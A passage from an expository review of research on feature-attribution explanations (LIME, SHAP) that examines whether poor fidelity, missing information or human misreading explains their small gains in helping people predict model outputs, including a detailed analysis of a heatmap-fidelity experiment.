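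Failures can be common, though. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the simple models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For the input $x = 1$ and a background in which $x$ averages 0 and $x^n$ averages between 0.5 and 1, the score has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of these models. For example, $x^2 - x$ is rising at $x = 1$, but its score is −0.6 if $x^2$ averages 0.6 in the background. The figure of a quarter covers only this family of formulas, so it doesn't carry over to trained networks.

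The theorem covers interventional SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work. LIME does not satisfy completeness, so it needs a separate argument.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* supplies one for the binned version of LIME that is the default for numerical tables. With $p$ bins per feature and a wide kernel, the coefficient of feature $j$ approaches

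$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z) \mid z_j \text{ in the input's bin}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where $z$ is a random perturbation. This equals the average output when the feature is in the input's bin minus the average output when it is in any other. Two models with the same averages get the same coefficient, however differently they behave inside the bin. LIME also gives the same explanation, apart from noise, to every input that falls in the same bins. As *Explaining the Explainer* notes, binning removes LIME's obvious link to the model's slope.

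In the one-feature example with four bins, the input 0.8 falls in the top bin, from 0.75 to 1. The rising model averages 0.875 in that bin and 0.375 elsewhere, so LIME's coefficient is 0.5. The peaked model averages 0.5 both inside and outside the bin, so its coefficient is 0, although its output is falling steeply there and depends only on this feature. LIME's coefficients distinguish these two models, but the rising model gets the same coefficient as one that matches it up to 0.75 and then outputs 1.75 minus the feature's value. Those two models both output 0.875 when the feature is 0.875, but their outputs are changing in opposite directions at that point.

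LIME's coefficients still contain some information. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that a feature the model doesn't use gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. A clearly nonzero coefficient therefore shows that the model uses the feature somewhere, though not necessarily near the input.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether ordinary training avoids the problem by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. Average accuracy was between 80 and 100 percent on the seven classification datasets. For each network, they explained 20 test inputs. They found the network's true behavior by making 20 copies of an input and moving one feature by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction.

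One task was to decide whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it would. The other was to decide whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, varying more than in 80 percent of comparison cases. A computer made each decision by checking whether the score exceeded a threshold, using the score's absolute size in the sensitivity task. The researchers tried 40 thresholds and plotted the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms.

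In Bilodeau and colleagues' tests, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every plot. Slopes, averaged slopes and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. The results are reported as curves without a summary number, so "close to random" can't be converted into a percentage of correct answers. Their version of LIME sampled near the input and didn't group feature values into bins, which makes its coefficients resemble slopes, so its better results don't show that default LIME would do as well.

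The decision rule in the first task puts SHAP at a disadvantage. If a linear model's output rises with income, people who earn less than average get a negative SHAP score for income. A rule that takes a positive score to mean "more income raises the output" would be wrong about all of them. But a reader who also checked whether each person's income was above or below average could always work out the right direction. The experiment shows that a natural way of reading SHAP scores fails on real networks, but it does not show how well an informed reader could do.

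### Querying the model directly

Someone who can run the model doesn't need to infer its behavior from scores. A single query at 0.9 is enough to tell the rising model from the peaked one. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random queries are needed to detect that a feature matters. Suppose the output can't change by more than $L$ times the change in the feature, and the user wants to know whether moving the feature by up to $\delta$ ever raises the output by at least $\varepsilon$. With $n$ queries, the user never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with a probability of at least

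$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If $L$ is 1, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, five queries detect the effect 92 percent of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require roughly 20,000.

The theorem does not apply to queries, because they return the model's outputs at the inputs in question. LIME and Kernel SHAP also run the model thousands of times, but they reduce the results to one number per feature, and different sets of results can produce the same number.

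In a simulation test, querying the model on the test input would reveal the answer. People can query it during training, as Arora and colleagues' participants did by editing hotel reviews. But each query shows only what the model does with one input, so people still have to generalize.

### Wrong scores and uninformative scores

If SHAP's software estimated a score of 0.1 for the rising model, more sampling or a better algorithm would correct the error. *Verified SHAP* (2026), for example, computes provable bounds on the exact Shapley values of neural networks. But the exact value is 0.3 for both the rising and the peaked model, so even perfect bounds would not show what either model does at 0.9.

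Estimation error and missing information can cause the same mistake. A reader who expects the peaked model's output to rise will be wrong whether the displayed score is an accurate 0.3 or an inaccurate 0.4, so comparing the reader's prediction with the model's output can't identify the cause. Recomputing the score exactly can help identify it. If the reader still makes the mistake with the exact score, estimation error isn't the cause.

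*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines when an exact explanation reveals anything about other inputs. The user starts with a set of models they consider possible, such as all decision trees. The model's prediction for one input narrows the set to models that make that prediction, and the explanation narrows it to those that would also receive that explanation. The explanation is informative if, for some random samples of other inputs, it rules out a combination of outputs for those inputs that the prediction alone allowed.

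By this definition, exact SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores for an input depend on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. When features are continuous, a new input almost never shares an exact value with the explained one. A deep enough tree can put each new input in its own region and give it any output without changing the scores. This holds even for sums of one-feature trees and for any finite number of explanations, so studying 16 examples wouldn't help.

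SHAP becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth. However, the definition covers only whether an explanation rules something out with certainty. A limit of 1,000 levels would make SHAP informative, even if the user learned almost nothing. An uninformative explanation could still make some outputs more likely than others. Günther and colleagues leave both the amount of information and inferences about likelihood to future work. They add that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or debugging, and that an informative one isn't necessarily helpful.

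In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), the same group plotted SHAP scores from a model that predicts heart disease. The plot showed the scores for age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The scores rose with age, so a doctor would expect the model to predict a higher risk if the patient were older. But when the researchers increased only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell. Changing the age can also change the scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age doesn't show those changes.

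This can't happen in an additive model, where each feature makes a separate contribution to the output, so a change in a feature's SHAP score equals the change in the output. The peaked model is additive because it has only one feature. When that feature rises from 0.8 to 0.9, its score falls from 0.3 to −0.1 and the output falls from 0.8 to 0.4, a drop of 0.4 in both. In a model with interactions, a reader can't tell from the scores alone whether this reading is safe.

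The proposed remedy is an "explanation card" that states which conclusions a reader can draw. For the heart-disease model, the card adds two lines to the plot. One shows the largest change in the prediction from varying any similar patient's age, and the other shows the smallest. If the lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to use the plot to predict the effect of age. The lines come from running the model on altered inputs, so they give information that the SHAP scores lack.

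### What participants could have known

LIME's explanations had a similar gap in Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test. On the income data, LIME's weight for a person's occupation compares it with a mixture of the others, so it doesn't show the effect of switching to the specific occupation in an edited example. Yet LIME's only clear gain in people's predictions was on these data, so if that gain was real, the weights were useful despite the omission.

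Missing information could also explain Arora and colleagues' result with exact word weights, although the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to their logistic regression. The participants in Jalali and colleagues' study who found the explanations insufficient may have been right, or they may have overlooked something in them. Neither study calculated how accurately a perfect reader of the explanations could have predicted the model.

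Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to calculate how much an explanation could help with a defined task. They compare the best average result an ideal user could achieve from the explanation alone with the best achievable without any information about the case. If the difference is small, a clearer display or better training can't help people much. If it is large but people don't gain much, the problem lies in how they use the explanation.

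In Guo and colleagues' medical example, the user decides whether a patient needs a biopsy. LIME and SHAP explanations helped the ideal user less than a similar case did, and all of them helped far less than the patient's full data. This is indirect evidence about simulation, because the user had to judge the disease rather than predict the model's output. Guo and colleagues also grouped similar explanations before the calculation, which may have discarded useful detail. Their method could be applied to a simulation test, where the user predicts the model's output on a new input, and would then set an upper limit on how much participants could have gained from the scores.

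## The view that readers do not use what explanations contain

An explanation can contain everything needed to predict a model's output and still not help, because people may forget it, misread it or ignore it. If that is why gains are small, making the scores more accurate or complete will help little. Researchers have often suggested this view after disappointing results, but few have tested it.

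### Forgetting

In Hase and Bansal's forward test, people could not look back at the explained examples while they made predictions, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. In the counterfactual test, the explanation stayed next to the edited input. If forgetting were the main problem, explanations should have helped more there.

Prototype explanations fit that pattern: they produced a small loss on the forward test and a gain on the counterfactual one. Hase and Bansal suggest that these explanations may help only when people see them alongside the input. But the 12-point difference between the two results is uncertain by about 13 points either way, if the results are independent. LIME's gains on the two tests were almost equal, so keeping its scores in view made no apparent difference.

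Arora and colleagues put less strain on memory by mixing test reviews in with the training reviews, but they found no clear gain either. At least one group remembered what it had seen. These participants worked with BERT, and in training they saw lists of the 20 words most strongly tied to each label in a linear model trained to imitate BERT. In the test rounds, which showed no explanations, 18 percent of their insertions and 17 percent of their deletions still involved listed words. Their test edits lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points on average, compared with 9.2 points for people who never saw explanations. But they predicted only 55.7 percent of labels correctly, compared with 57.1 percent without explanations.

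These people remembered useful words and applied them, but still couldn't tell which label the model would give a whole review, so forgetting doesn't explain that result. However, the accuracy figures cover all 30 reviews, including the first few, when nobody had learned much, so they could hide a small improvement toward the end.

Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, tested memory more directly. They asked 160 people to predict the house prices that a random forest would estimate from four features. Each person saw one kind of linear explanation. One group saw LIME weights, which change from house to house, and another saw a single set of weights for all houses. The other two groups saw one set for ordinary houses and another for those of at least 2,500 square feet. For each of 30 houses, people predicted the forest's estimate with the weights hidden, predicted it again with the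 weights visible, and then saw the estimate.

With the weights hidden, people also estimated the price that the explanation itself would give. The single-set and LIME groups were off by about $232,000 on average, for houses with an average price of about $590,000. The interface did the arithmetic for anyone who typed in weights, so most of this error probably came from not knowing the weights. Poor fidelity can't cause this error, because the task was to reproduce the explanation's output, whether or not it matched the forest's. The single-set group had only four weights and a constant to learn, so their error is good evidence of forgetting.

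Forgetting explains the LIME group's results less convincingly. LIME fitted the forest best, with an average error of about $32,000, compared with $68,000 for the single set of weights. While the weights were visible, the LIME group predicted the forest about as well as the two groups with separate weights for large houses. Once the weights were hidden, its error on large houses was about $105,000 greater than theirs. Bo and colleagues conclude that people didn't keep the understanding they had while LIME's weights were visible.

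However, readers can't infer LIME's weights for one house from its weights for another. One of the LIME explanations, for a 1,500-square-foot house, matched the forest's price to within 0.1 percent, but its weights implied that another 1,000 square feet would lower the price by $18,000. Someone who remembered those weights perfectly and applied them to a much larger house could predict the forest's price less accurately than someone who had forgotten them. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether LIME produced a simulation gain.

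### How people reason with scores

In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim studied how people reason with scores, because earlier researchers had mostly relied on conjecture to explain weak results. They began by asking 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting a model's label. Some trials had no explanation. Others showed signed attributions, with bars pointing toward one label or the other, or unsigned importance scores, which show how much a feature mattered but not in which direction. The students used four strategies:

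- They picked a few features that seemed to matter in general and compared the new case with earlier ones on those features. Everyone did this when there was no explanation, and some people went back to it when the scores confused them.
- They looked at the features with the largest scores in the current case and recalled earlier cases with similar values.
- They added up the evidence for each label. Many did this roughly, by comparing the longest bars or counting the bars on each side.
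- They looked for patterns in the scores alone. One student chose the first label whenever one feature's score was larger than another's, whatever the features' values were.

Everyone who saw signed attributions added them up. People who saw unsigned scores used all four strategies, and those who added the scores had to guess each feature's direction from earlier cases.

The main study had 335 online participants. Each worked with one of three datasets, all with five features, and saw signed scores, unsigned scores or no explanations. LIME produced the scores for the income and wine data, and SHAP produced them for the forest data. In each of two sessions, participants practiced on ten cases and saw the model's answer after each. Those in the explanation groups then took two 18-case tests, one with the scores visible and one with them hidden. The table shows the percentage of the model's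 labels that participants predicted correctly.

| | Income (LIME) | Wine (LIME) | Forest (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw explanations | 68.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| Signed scores, hidden in the test | 79.7 | 66.7 | 56.6 |
| Signed scores, visible in the test | 85.8 | 83.8 | 94.7 |
| Unsigned scores, hidden in the test | 73.7 | 69.1 | 58.6 |
| Unsigned scores, visible in the test | 80.1 | 65.4 | 61.7 |

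People were most accurate in tests that showed signed scores, where they could add up the bars to work out the model's answer. On the forest data, people got 94.7 percent right when they could see the SHAP scores. Without the scores, the same people did no better than those who had never seen an explanation.

Only the tests with hidden scores measure what people learned. On those tests, people who had trained with signed scores did better than people who never saw explanations by 11.3 points on the income data and 5.4 points on the wine data, but did 1.4 points worse on the forest data. Rawshan and colleagues report that training with explanations generally produced a significant improvement, though the pattern varied by dataset. LIME and SHAP can therefore help people predict a model. The gain on the income data is close to the 11.25 points that Hase and Bansal found for LIME on data from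 the same source. The two studies used different models and tests, but their agreement makes the earlier result seem less likely to be due to chance.

The size of these gains is uncertain. Rawshan and colleagues assigned far fewer people to the group without explanations than to the others; their stated proportions imply only about 16 per dataset. The explanation groups also had more chances to learn, because they predicted every practice case twice. Those who took the test with visible scores first could also work out the model's answers for 18 more cases. The study used SHAP only on the forest data, so the lack of a gain there could have come from SHAP, the data or the model.

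### What people do when the scores are gone

To infer which strategy each person used in the tests, Rawshan and colleagues built simulated users and found the version that best matched the person's answers. A simulated user predicts by recalling earlier cases. When it judges a new case $x$, an earlier case $x'$ gets the weight

$$S(x,x') = \frac{e^{-\alpha\, d(x,x')}}{\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two cases, $\Delta t$ is the time since the user saw $x'$, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A case seen four times as long ago counts half as much, and the user can't recall very old cases at all. The probability of choosing a label is that label's share of the total weight. A simulated user who adds up scores from memory recalls cases in which each feature had a similar value, then uses them to guess which label the feature favors.

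When the scores disappeared, only 32 to 65 percent of people who had trained with signed scores kept adding them up, depending on the dataset. The rest went back to comparing cases on a few fixed features, like people who had never seen an explanation. Those who kept adding predicted the model more accurately. But they chose their own strategy, so they may have been more attentive or better at the task.

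Some people ignored scores they could see. In tests that showed unsigned scores, the strategy that ignores them best matched 22 to 35 percent of people. Across the whole study, random guessing best matched another 14 percent.

These percentages depend on the simulated users. Each match was based on 18 two-way choices, and the only candidates were random guessing and the strategies that 20 students had described. The simulated users matched individual answers more closely than standard machine-learning models did, but on a measure that penalizes extra parameters, a neural network did better for people who saw signed scores. The simulations also provide little evidence about how much people forget, because Rawshan and colleagues took the rate of forgetting from earlier psychological research and did not ask participants what they remembered.

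Other studies also find that people differ in how they use explanations. *Rules or Weights?* needed two strategies to describe how people predict from linear weights. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) built their own simulated users and found that these predicted the decisions of top-performing participants best.

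Rawshan and colleagues' simulated users did slightly worse with signed scores from LIME than with signed scores from SHAP, "perhaps due to its poorer AI faithfulness." This is a conjecture, because they did not measure the fidelity of either method's scores, but the design gives it some support. The simulated users had the same range of strategies and abilities with both methods, so the difference probably came from the scores. But SHAP scores add up to the model's output and LIME scores need not, so SHAP's may simply have made the answer easier to work out.

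### Exact weights that people could not use

People can struggle even when they can see an exact and complete explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a linear model of apartment prices in New York. The two-feature version prices an apartment at $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. The eight-feature version keeps those numbers and adds six features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway.

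Each participant worked with one of the two versions of the model, and half of them saw its weights. After practicing on ten apartments, they estimated what the model would predict for new ones. The weights stayed on screen, so participants didn't have to memorize them. They were the model's own weights, so fidelity was perfect.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw the weights of a two-feature model predicted it more accurately than any other group, but people who saw the weights of an eight-feature model did worse than every other group, including those who saw no weights. They had predicted the first result but noticed the second only afterward. Both results appeared in an experiment with 1,250 participants, including a group with no model, and again in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

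Participants shown eight weights could have predicted the model as well as those shown two. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose test apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature versions of the model gave the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000. For a one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet, the two-feature version gives $1,015,000 and the eight-feature version gives $957,560, so both round to $1 million. A reader who ignored the six extra weights would have found the right answer, but could not tell from the display that it was safe to ignore them.

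Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the poor results to information overload. They tested that idea directly only on a different task, in which people had to notice that the model was overpricing odd apartments, such as one with three bathrooms and one bedroom. People who saw the model's weights were worse at this, but the disadvantage disappeared when a message pointed out the odd combination. Overload is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the poor results at predicting the model's output.

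The result also may not carry over fully to LIME and SHAP. Readers of the linear model had to multiply each feature's weight by its value and add the products. LIME and SHAP displays usually show each feature's contribution already calculated, so readers only have to add. In the simulations by Rawshan and colleagues, more features made predictions more accurate when signed scores were visible and less accurate when all scores were hidden.

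A short list of weights may also be easier to remember. In a pilot, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. People who had seen the model's two weights gave estimates closer to its prediction than other groups did. The researchers suspect that these people had learned the weights from earlier apartments.

### Misreading

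Some people draw conclusions that the scores don't support. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants usually understood which features mattered most for a loan applicant, but four of them also took the sign and size of a feature's score as evidence of which way to change the feature. The rising and peaked models above show why this is a mistake.

According to *Explanation Navigator*, participants filled gaps in the explanations with plausible assumptions of their own. The resulting errors involve both the reader and the explanation. Better instructions could stop readers from making such assumptions, but readers would still not know what happens when a feature changes.

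*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) measured how well people understood six kinds of explanation display. The average score was 41.2 for LIME, 39.7 and 38.7 for two kinds of SHAP plot, and 23.0 for Anchors. People did better with displays that showed the size and direction of each feature's effect. LIME and SHAP are therefore among the easier displays to read, which makes misreading a less likely reason that they help people so little in predicting models.

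Experiments on prediction also tend to exclude people who misread the display badly. Rawshan and colleagues rejected 165 people, a third of their recruits, for failing questions about the explanations. In the study by Bo and colleagues, 336 people failed the screening and 160 passed. Small gains among those who pass must have a cause other than bad misreading, such as subtler misreadings that the questions don't detect. People who see these displays without training or screening probably misread them more often than the published results suggest.

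### Following highlights that don't help

The hotel-review study provides the clearest evidence against the idea that people ignore explanations. Arora and colleagues recorded which words people edited first when they tried to lower BERT's confidence. With LIME highlights, 57 percent of first deletions and 67 percent of first substitutions were of words in the most strongly highlighted fifth. If people had ignored the highlights, both figures would have been about 20 percent.

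Following LIME's highlights did not help people lower BERT's confidence. In the training rounds, with the highlights on screen and updating after every edit, people lowered it by 10.2 points on average, compared with 10.7 points for people with no highlights. People whose highlights came from the linear model that imitated BERT lowered it by 22.6 points. All three groups had the same task and the same model, so people could use highlights when they were useful.

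Neither forgetting nor inattention explains LIME's failure in those rounds. Its scores may have misrepresented BERT, or they may have accurately described the effect of deleting words but been little help in choosing replacements. The rules also required people to preserve the reviewer's opinion of the hotel, which may have prevented them from editing some of the words LIME highlighted. Arora and colleagues did not measure how accurately the highlights described BERT, so their results can't show which of these possibilities is correct.

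## Whether making explanations less accurate makes people predict worse

If poor fidelity explains the small gains, people should predict a model less well when its explanations become less accurate. Fidelity should matter less if the scores omit what people need to make predictions, or if people don't use the scores. Comparing LIME with SHAP can't isolate the effect of fidelity, because their displays also look different and show different amounts of information. Baer and colleagues used one kind of display and varied only the fidelity of the explanations.

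### An experiment with a known answer

Baer and colleagues generated curves of 200 points. Each began as a random walk, which moves up or down by a random amount at every point. They then added a peak or a valley 30 points wide at a random position. Curves with an added peak were Class A, and those with an added valley were Class B. The random walk produced other peaks and valleys of about the same size, so it was hard to tell by eye which one decided the class. The researchers told participants that an AI had classified the curves, but they had used their own rule instead of training a model, so they knew exactly which part of each curve mattered.

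A heatmap over each curve highlighted the region that the AI had supposedly used. For one group of participants, the highlighted region matched the true one. For three other groups, the researchers shifted it left or right so that it overlapped the true region by 85, 70 or 55 percent. Fidelity in this experiment therefore means overlap with a known cause. Every heatmap, including those with full overlap, contained the same amount of random noise to make it look like a real attribution.

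The heatmap showed where to look but not whether the curve had a peak or a valley there, so, unlike with a complete SHAP display, people couldn't read the answer from the heatmap alone.

The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw heatmaps from only one of the four levels. They predicted how the AI would classify 20 training curves and saw the AI's answer after each one. They then made predictions for 20 test curves without feedback. The heatmaps stayed on screen in both phases. Half the curves belonged to each class, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

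### How far accuracy fell

| Overlap with the true region | People | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons in advance and ran two tests on each. The first checks whether accuracy fell at all. A non-significant result doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same, because a study can easily miss a real drop. The second, a non-inferiority test, checks whether the data rule out a drop of at least 10 points (two extra mistakes on the 20 test curves). It assumes the drop is at least that large unless the observed drop is clearly smaller.

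| Comparison | Difference in points (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 (−14.8 to +1.7) | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | Meaningful drop |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | Meaningful drop |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 (−14.2 to −1.9) | Meaningful drop |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 (−7.0 to +3.2) | No meaningful difference |

A "meaningful drop" is a significant one that might be as large as 10 points. The researchers did not correct for making five comparisons, but all three of these drops would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, because their largest p-value is .006 and the corrected threshold is .01.

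The comparison between 85 and 100 percent failed both tests. The observed drop was 6.6 points with a standard error of about 4.2, which puts it about 1.6 standard errors from zero and 0.8 from 10 points. Each test required about 1.66. The data are compatible with no drop and with a drop of more than 10 points, so they don't show that people can tolerate a 15 percent error.

The result is uncertain mainly because people who saw fully accurate heatmaps varied more than expected. Baer and colleagues chose their sample size by assuming a standard deviation of 17.3 points, but in that group it was 23.7. With the variation they found, a study would need about 125 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true drop of 6.6 points.

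They interpret the results to mean that people's predictions get worse once overlap falls below some threshold between 100 and 70 percent, and that further errors make little difference. They add that their data can't locate the threshold.

The flat part of the results has a simpler explanation, though. At 70 percent overlap, people were only 4.4 points above chance, so they had little accuracy left to lose. The first two reductions in overlap lowered accuracy by 6.6 and 8.1 points, which fits a steady decline that stops near chance. A developer therefore can't use these results to choose a level of fidelity above which errors are harmless.

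### Two groups behind the average

With fully accurate heatmaps, some people predicted the AI well while others stayed near chance. Of the 51 people who saw these heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. Someone guessing would do that less than 1 percent of the time, so nearly all of the 23 must have learned something. The whole group averaged 69 percent, so the other 28 averaged at most about 60 percent.

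At 70 and 55 percent overlap, nobody got more than 15 curves right. If all 98 people in these two groups had guessed, we would expect about two of them to get 15 or more right. The standard deviations of their scores, 13.1 and 12.5 points, are also close to the 11.2 points that guessing would produce. Lower fidelity therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than lowering everyone's score by a few points.

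People's descriptions of the rule show a similar pattern. After the test, Baer and colleagues asked participants what the AI used to tell the classes apart, and two coders checked whether each answer mentioned the local peaks or valleys. About 30 percent of people in the top two groups named the rule, compared with 6 percent in the bottom two.

However, naming the rule and predicting the AI did not always go together. In the group with full overlap, 12 of the 14 people who named the rule got at least 80 percent of the test curves right. But of the 23 people who did that well, nine described a wrong pattern and two said they had found none or described only the heatmap. These 11 may have learned something useful that they couldn't put into words.

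At 85 percent overlap, only 8 of the 17 people who named the rule got at least 80 percent right. Some of the others may have known what to look for but looked in slightly the wrong place. Seventeen people are too few to be sure, and the coders could count a brief mention of "peaks" as naming the rule.

At 70 percent overlap, only 8 percent of participants could name the rule, but 40 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Their own ratings would therefore not have revealed the problem. At full overlap, 59 percent agreed that they understood how it worked.

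### How a shifted heatmap could mislead

The size of the drop is surprising because the shifted heatmaps still contained useful information. Even at 55 percent overlap, they highlighted the middle of the true region, so someone who already knew the rule could have looked there and a little to either side.

The shift may have hurt people most while they were trying to learn the rule. A heatmap shifted to the right of a peak mainly covers a downward slope, and one shifted to the left of a valley also covers a downward slope, so a falling line under the highlight could belong to either class. Someone comparing the highlighted parts of several curves would find no consistent difference between the classes. Baer and colleagues note that the less accurate heatmaps partly highlighted features such as trends. People could therefore describe the highlighted parts correctly and still learn the wrong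 rule.

The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because each person saw the same level of accuracy in training and testing. A follow-up could train one group with accurate heatmaps and test them with shifted ones, and do the reverse with another group. If shifted heatmaps make people predict worse by interfering with learning, the group trained with accurate heatmaps should predict better.

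### What the competing views can claim

The experiment supports the central causal claim of the fidelity hypothesis. Baer and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups and kept the look of the heatmaps the same, so the highlight's position is the best explanation for the 14.6-point drop between full and 70 percent overlap.

The experiment also shows that high fidelity isn't enough for people to predict well. More than half the people with fully accurate heatmaps got fewer than 80 percent of the curves right, and the group's average was 31 points short of perfect. Part of that gap may be impossible to close, because the random walk sometimes hides the peak or valley even from someone who knows the rule. The researchers don't report the best score such a person could achieve.

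The heatmap highlighted a region but never showed what about it mattered, so people had to work this out from the feedback. Those who think attributions omit too much can cite this. But 23 people did well with the same heatmaps and feedback, so the display contained enough for a person who interpreted it correctly.

This somewhat supports the view that readers don't use the information in explanations. When asked for the AI's rule, six people with fully accurate heatmaps described only the heatmap, not any feature of the curve underneath. Others may not have tried very hard, which Baer and colleagues could not check in an online study. Readers also struggle to use the exact weights of transparent linear models.

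The effects of fidelity and reading skill also depend on each other. More accurate heatmaps raised the average because some people could use them. In a group where nobody could, better heatmaps would have made no difference. A study whose participants struggle to read the display could therefore find no effect of fidelity even if the scores were badly wrong.

### Applying the result to LIME and SHAP

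This result is hard to apply to LIME and SHAP, mainly because nobody knows where they fall on the experiment's scale. Neither Patel's R² scores nor Velmurugan and colleagues' precision scores can be converted into a percentage of overlap. Poor fidelity could account for a large part of the missing gain if typical LIME scores were as misleading as a heatmap with 70 percent overlap, but probably much less if they were closer to one with 95 percent.

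LIME and SHAP also make other kinds of errors. Baer and colleagues built their heatmaps by hand. Each inaccurate one highlighted a region right next to the true one, and every heatmap in a given group was off by the same distance. LIME, by contrast, can understate an effect or give a feature the wrong sign, and it may fit one input well and the next badly. The experiment didn't test whether people would learn the model's behavior from the accurate explanations in such a mixture, or whether the bad ones would confuse them because they can't tell which are which.

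The task was also unusual because people had no prior knowledge to use. Hase and Bansal's participants already did better than chance before they saw any explanations. People who start from a good guess can ignore a bad explanation, which would make fidelity matter less. But if they believe it, their accuracy can also fall further. The effect of fidelity on ordinary data could therefore be smaller or larger than in this experiment.

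Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment doesn't measure how much heatmaps improve people's predictions of the model. Baer and colleagues say they can't tell whether the less accurate heatmaps contained no usable information or drew attention away from the right region. A group without heatmaps would probably have scored near 50 percent, since the researchers designed the curves to be hard to classify by eye. Heatmaps that fully overlapped the right region would then have produced a gain of nearly 20 points. Even with such a group, the experiment would have been poor at detecting harm, because people who are already guessing can't do much worse.

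*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) measured how often people's answers about images agreed with an AI's classifications, with and without explanations. Explanations raised agreement by 8 percent on average, but the standard deviation across images was 17 percent, and on some images agreement fell. The fidelity hypothesis predicts this mix of gains and losses. However, the study treats the changes in agreement as a sign that the explanations varied in quality, so the same changes can't also be evidence that poor quality caused the losses. Some of the variation between images may also be chance.

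In that study, explanations increased agreement when the AI was wrong and slightly reduced it when the AI was right. People can often predict a correct AI's answer by answering the question themselves, so an explanation can help more when the AI is wrong. The experiment with curves did not test this difference because the AI was always right.

### Explanations that are plainly wrong

Three other experiments gave people explanations that were clearly wrong. All three measured how well people did a task with an AI's help, not how well they predicted the AI.

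Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to identify birds in photographs. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and then answered again. The AI's answers were wrong half the time, and so were the explanations. For some people the explanation was a written description of the bird, and for others it was three similar photographs. With written explanations, people who knew less about birds were right 48.8 percent of the time when the explanation was correct and 42.9 percent when it was incorrect. With photographs, the figures were 49.3 and 36.7 percent.

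In this study, a "correct" explanation is one that fits the species the AI named, which is different from fidelity to the model. The researchers chose the photographs by comparing features that a neural network had extracted from them. They counted a set of three birds as incorrect if at least two belonged to species other than the one the AI had named. Such a set could still accurately show which images had similar features in the network.

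The study also shows why task performance is a poor substitute for simulation, where the right response is the AI's answer even when that answer is wrong. When the AI was wrong, bird experts who had started with the right answer kept it 57 percent of the time if the example photographs were incorrect, but only 29 percent if the photographs were correct, meaning that they matched the AI's mistaken answer. The matching photographs made the mistake more convincing. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) also found that correct explanations can mislead people into agreeing with an AI that is wrong.

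*Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 students on 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated chatbot. In one puzzle, the chatbot correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out but said that the other words were colors, when they were names of flowers. Students were less accurate when a correct answer came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a good one (p < .001), but their confidence did not change significantly. The puzzles with misleading explanations were different from the others, but easier, so difficulty doesn't explain the result. The researchers call the study exploratory because it was so small.

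In these two studies, a wrong explanation may have lowered accuracy by making people distrust good advice, a point Baer and colleagues make about all three experiments. People can reject an answer because its explanation looks bad without learning anything false about how the AI works.

The third experiment comes closer to measuring what people learned. In *Don't Be Fooled: The Misinformation Effect of Explanations in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to classify buildings into three architectural styles. Forty people had no help, 40 saw only an AI's answer, 40 saw the answer with a correct explanation, and 40 saw it with an incorrect explanation. The AI's answers were always correct. Everyone then classified six more buildings without help.

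| Help in the main task | Accuracy with help | Later accuracy without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

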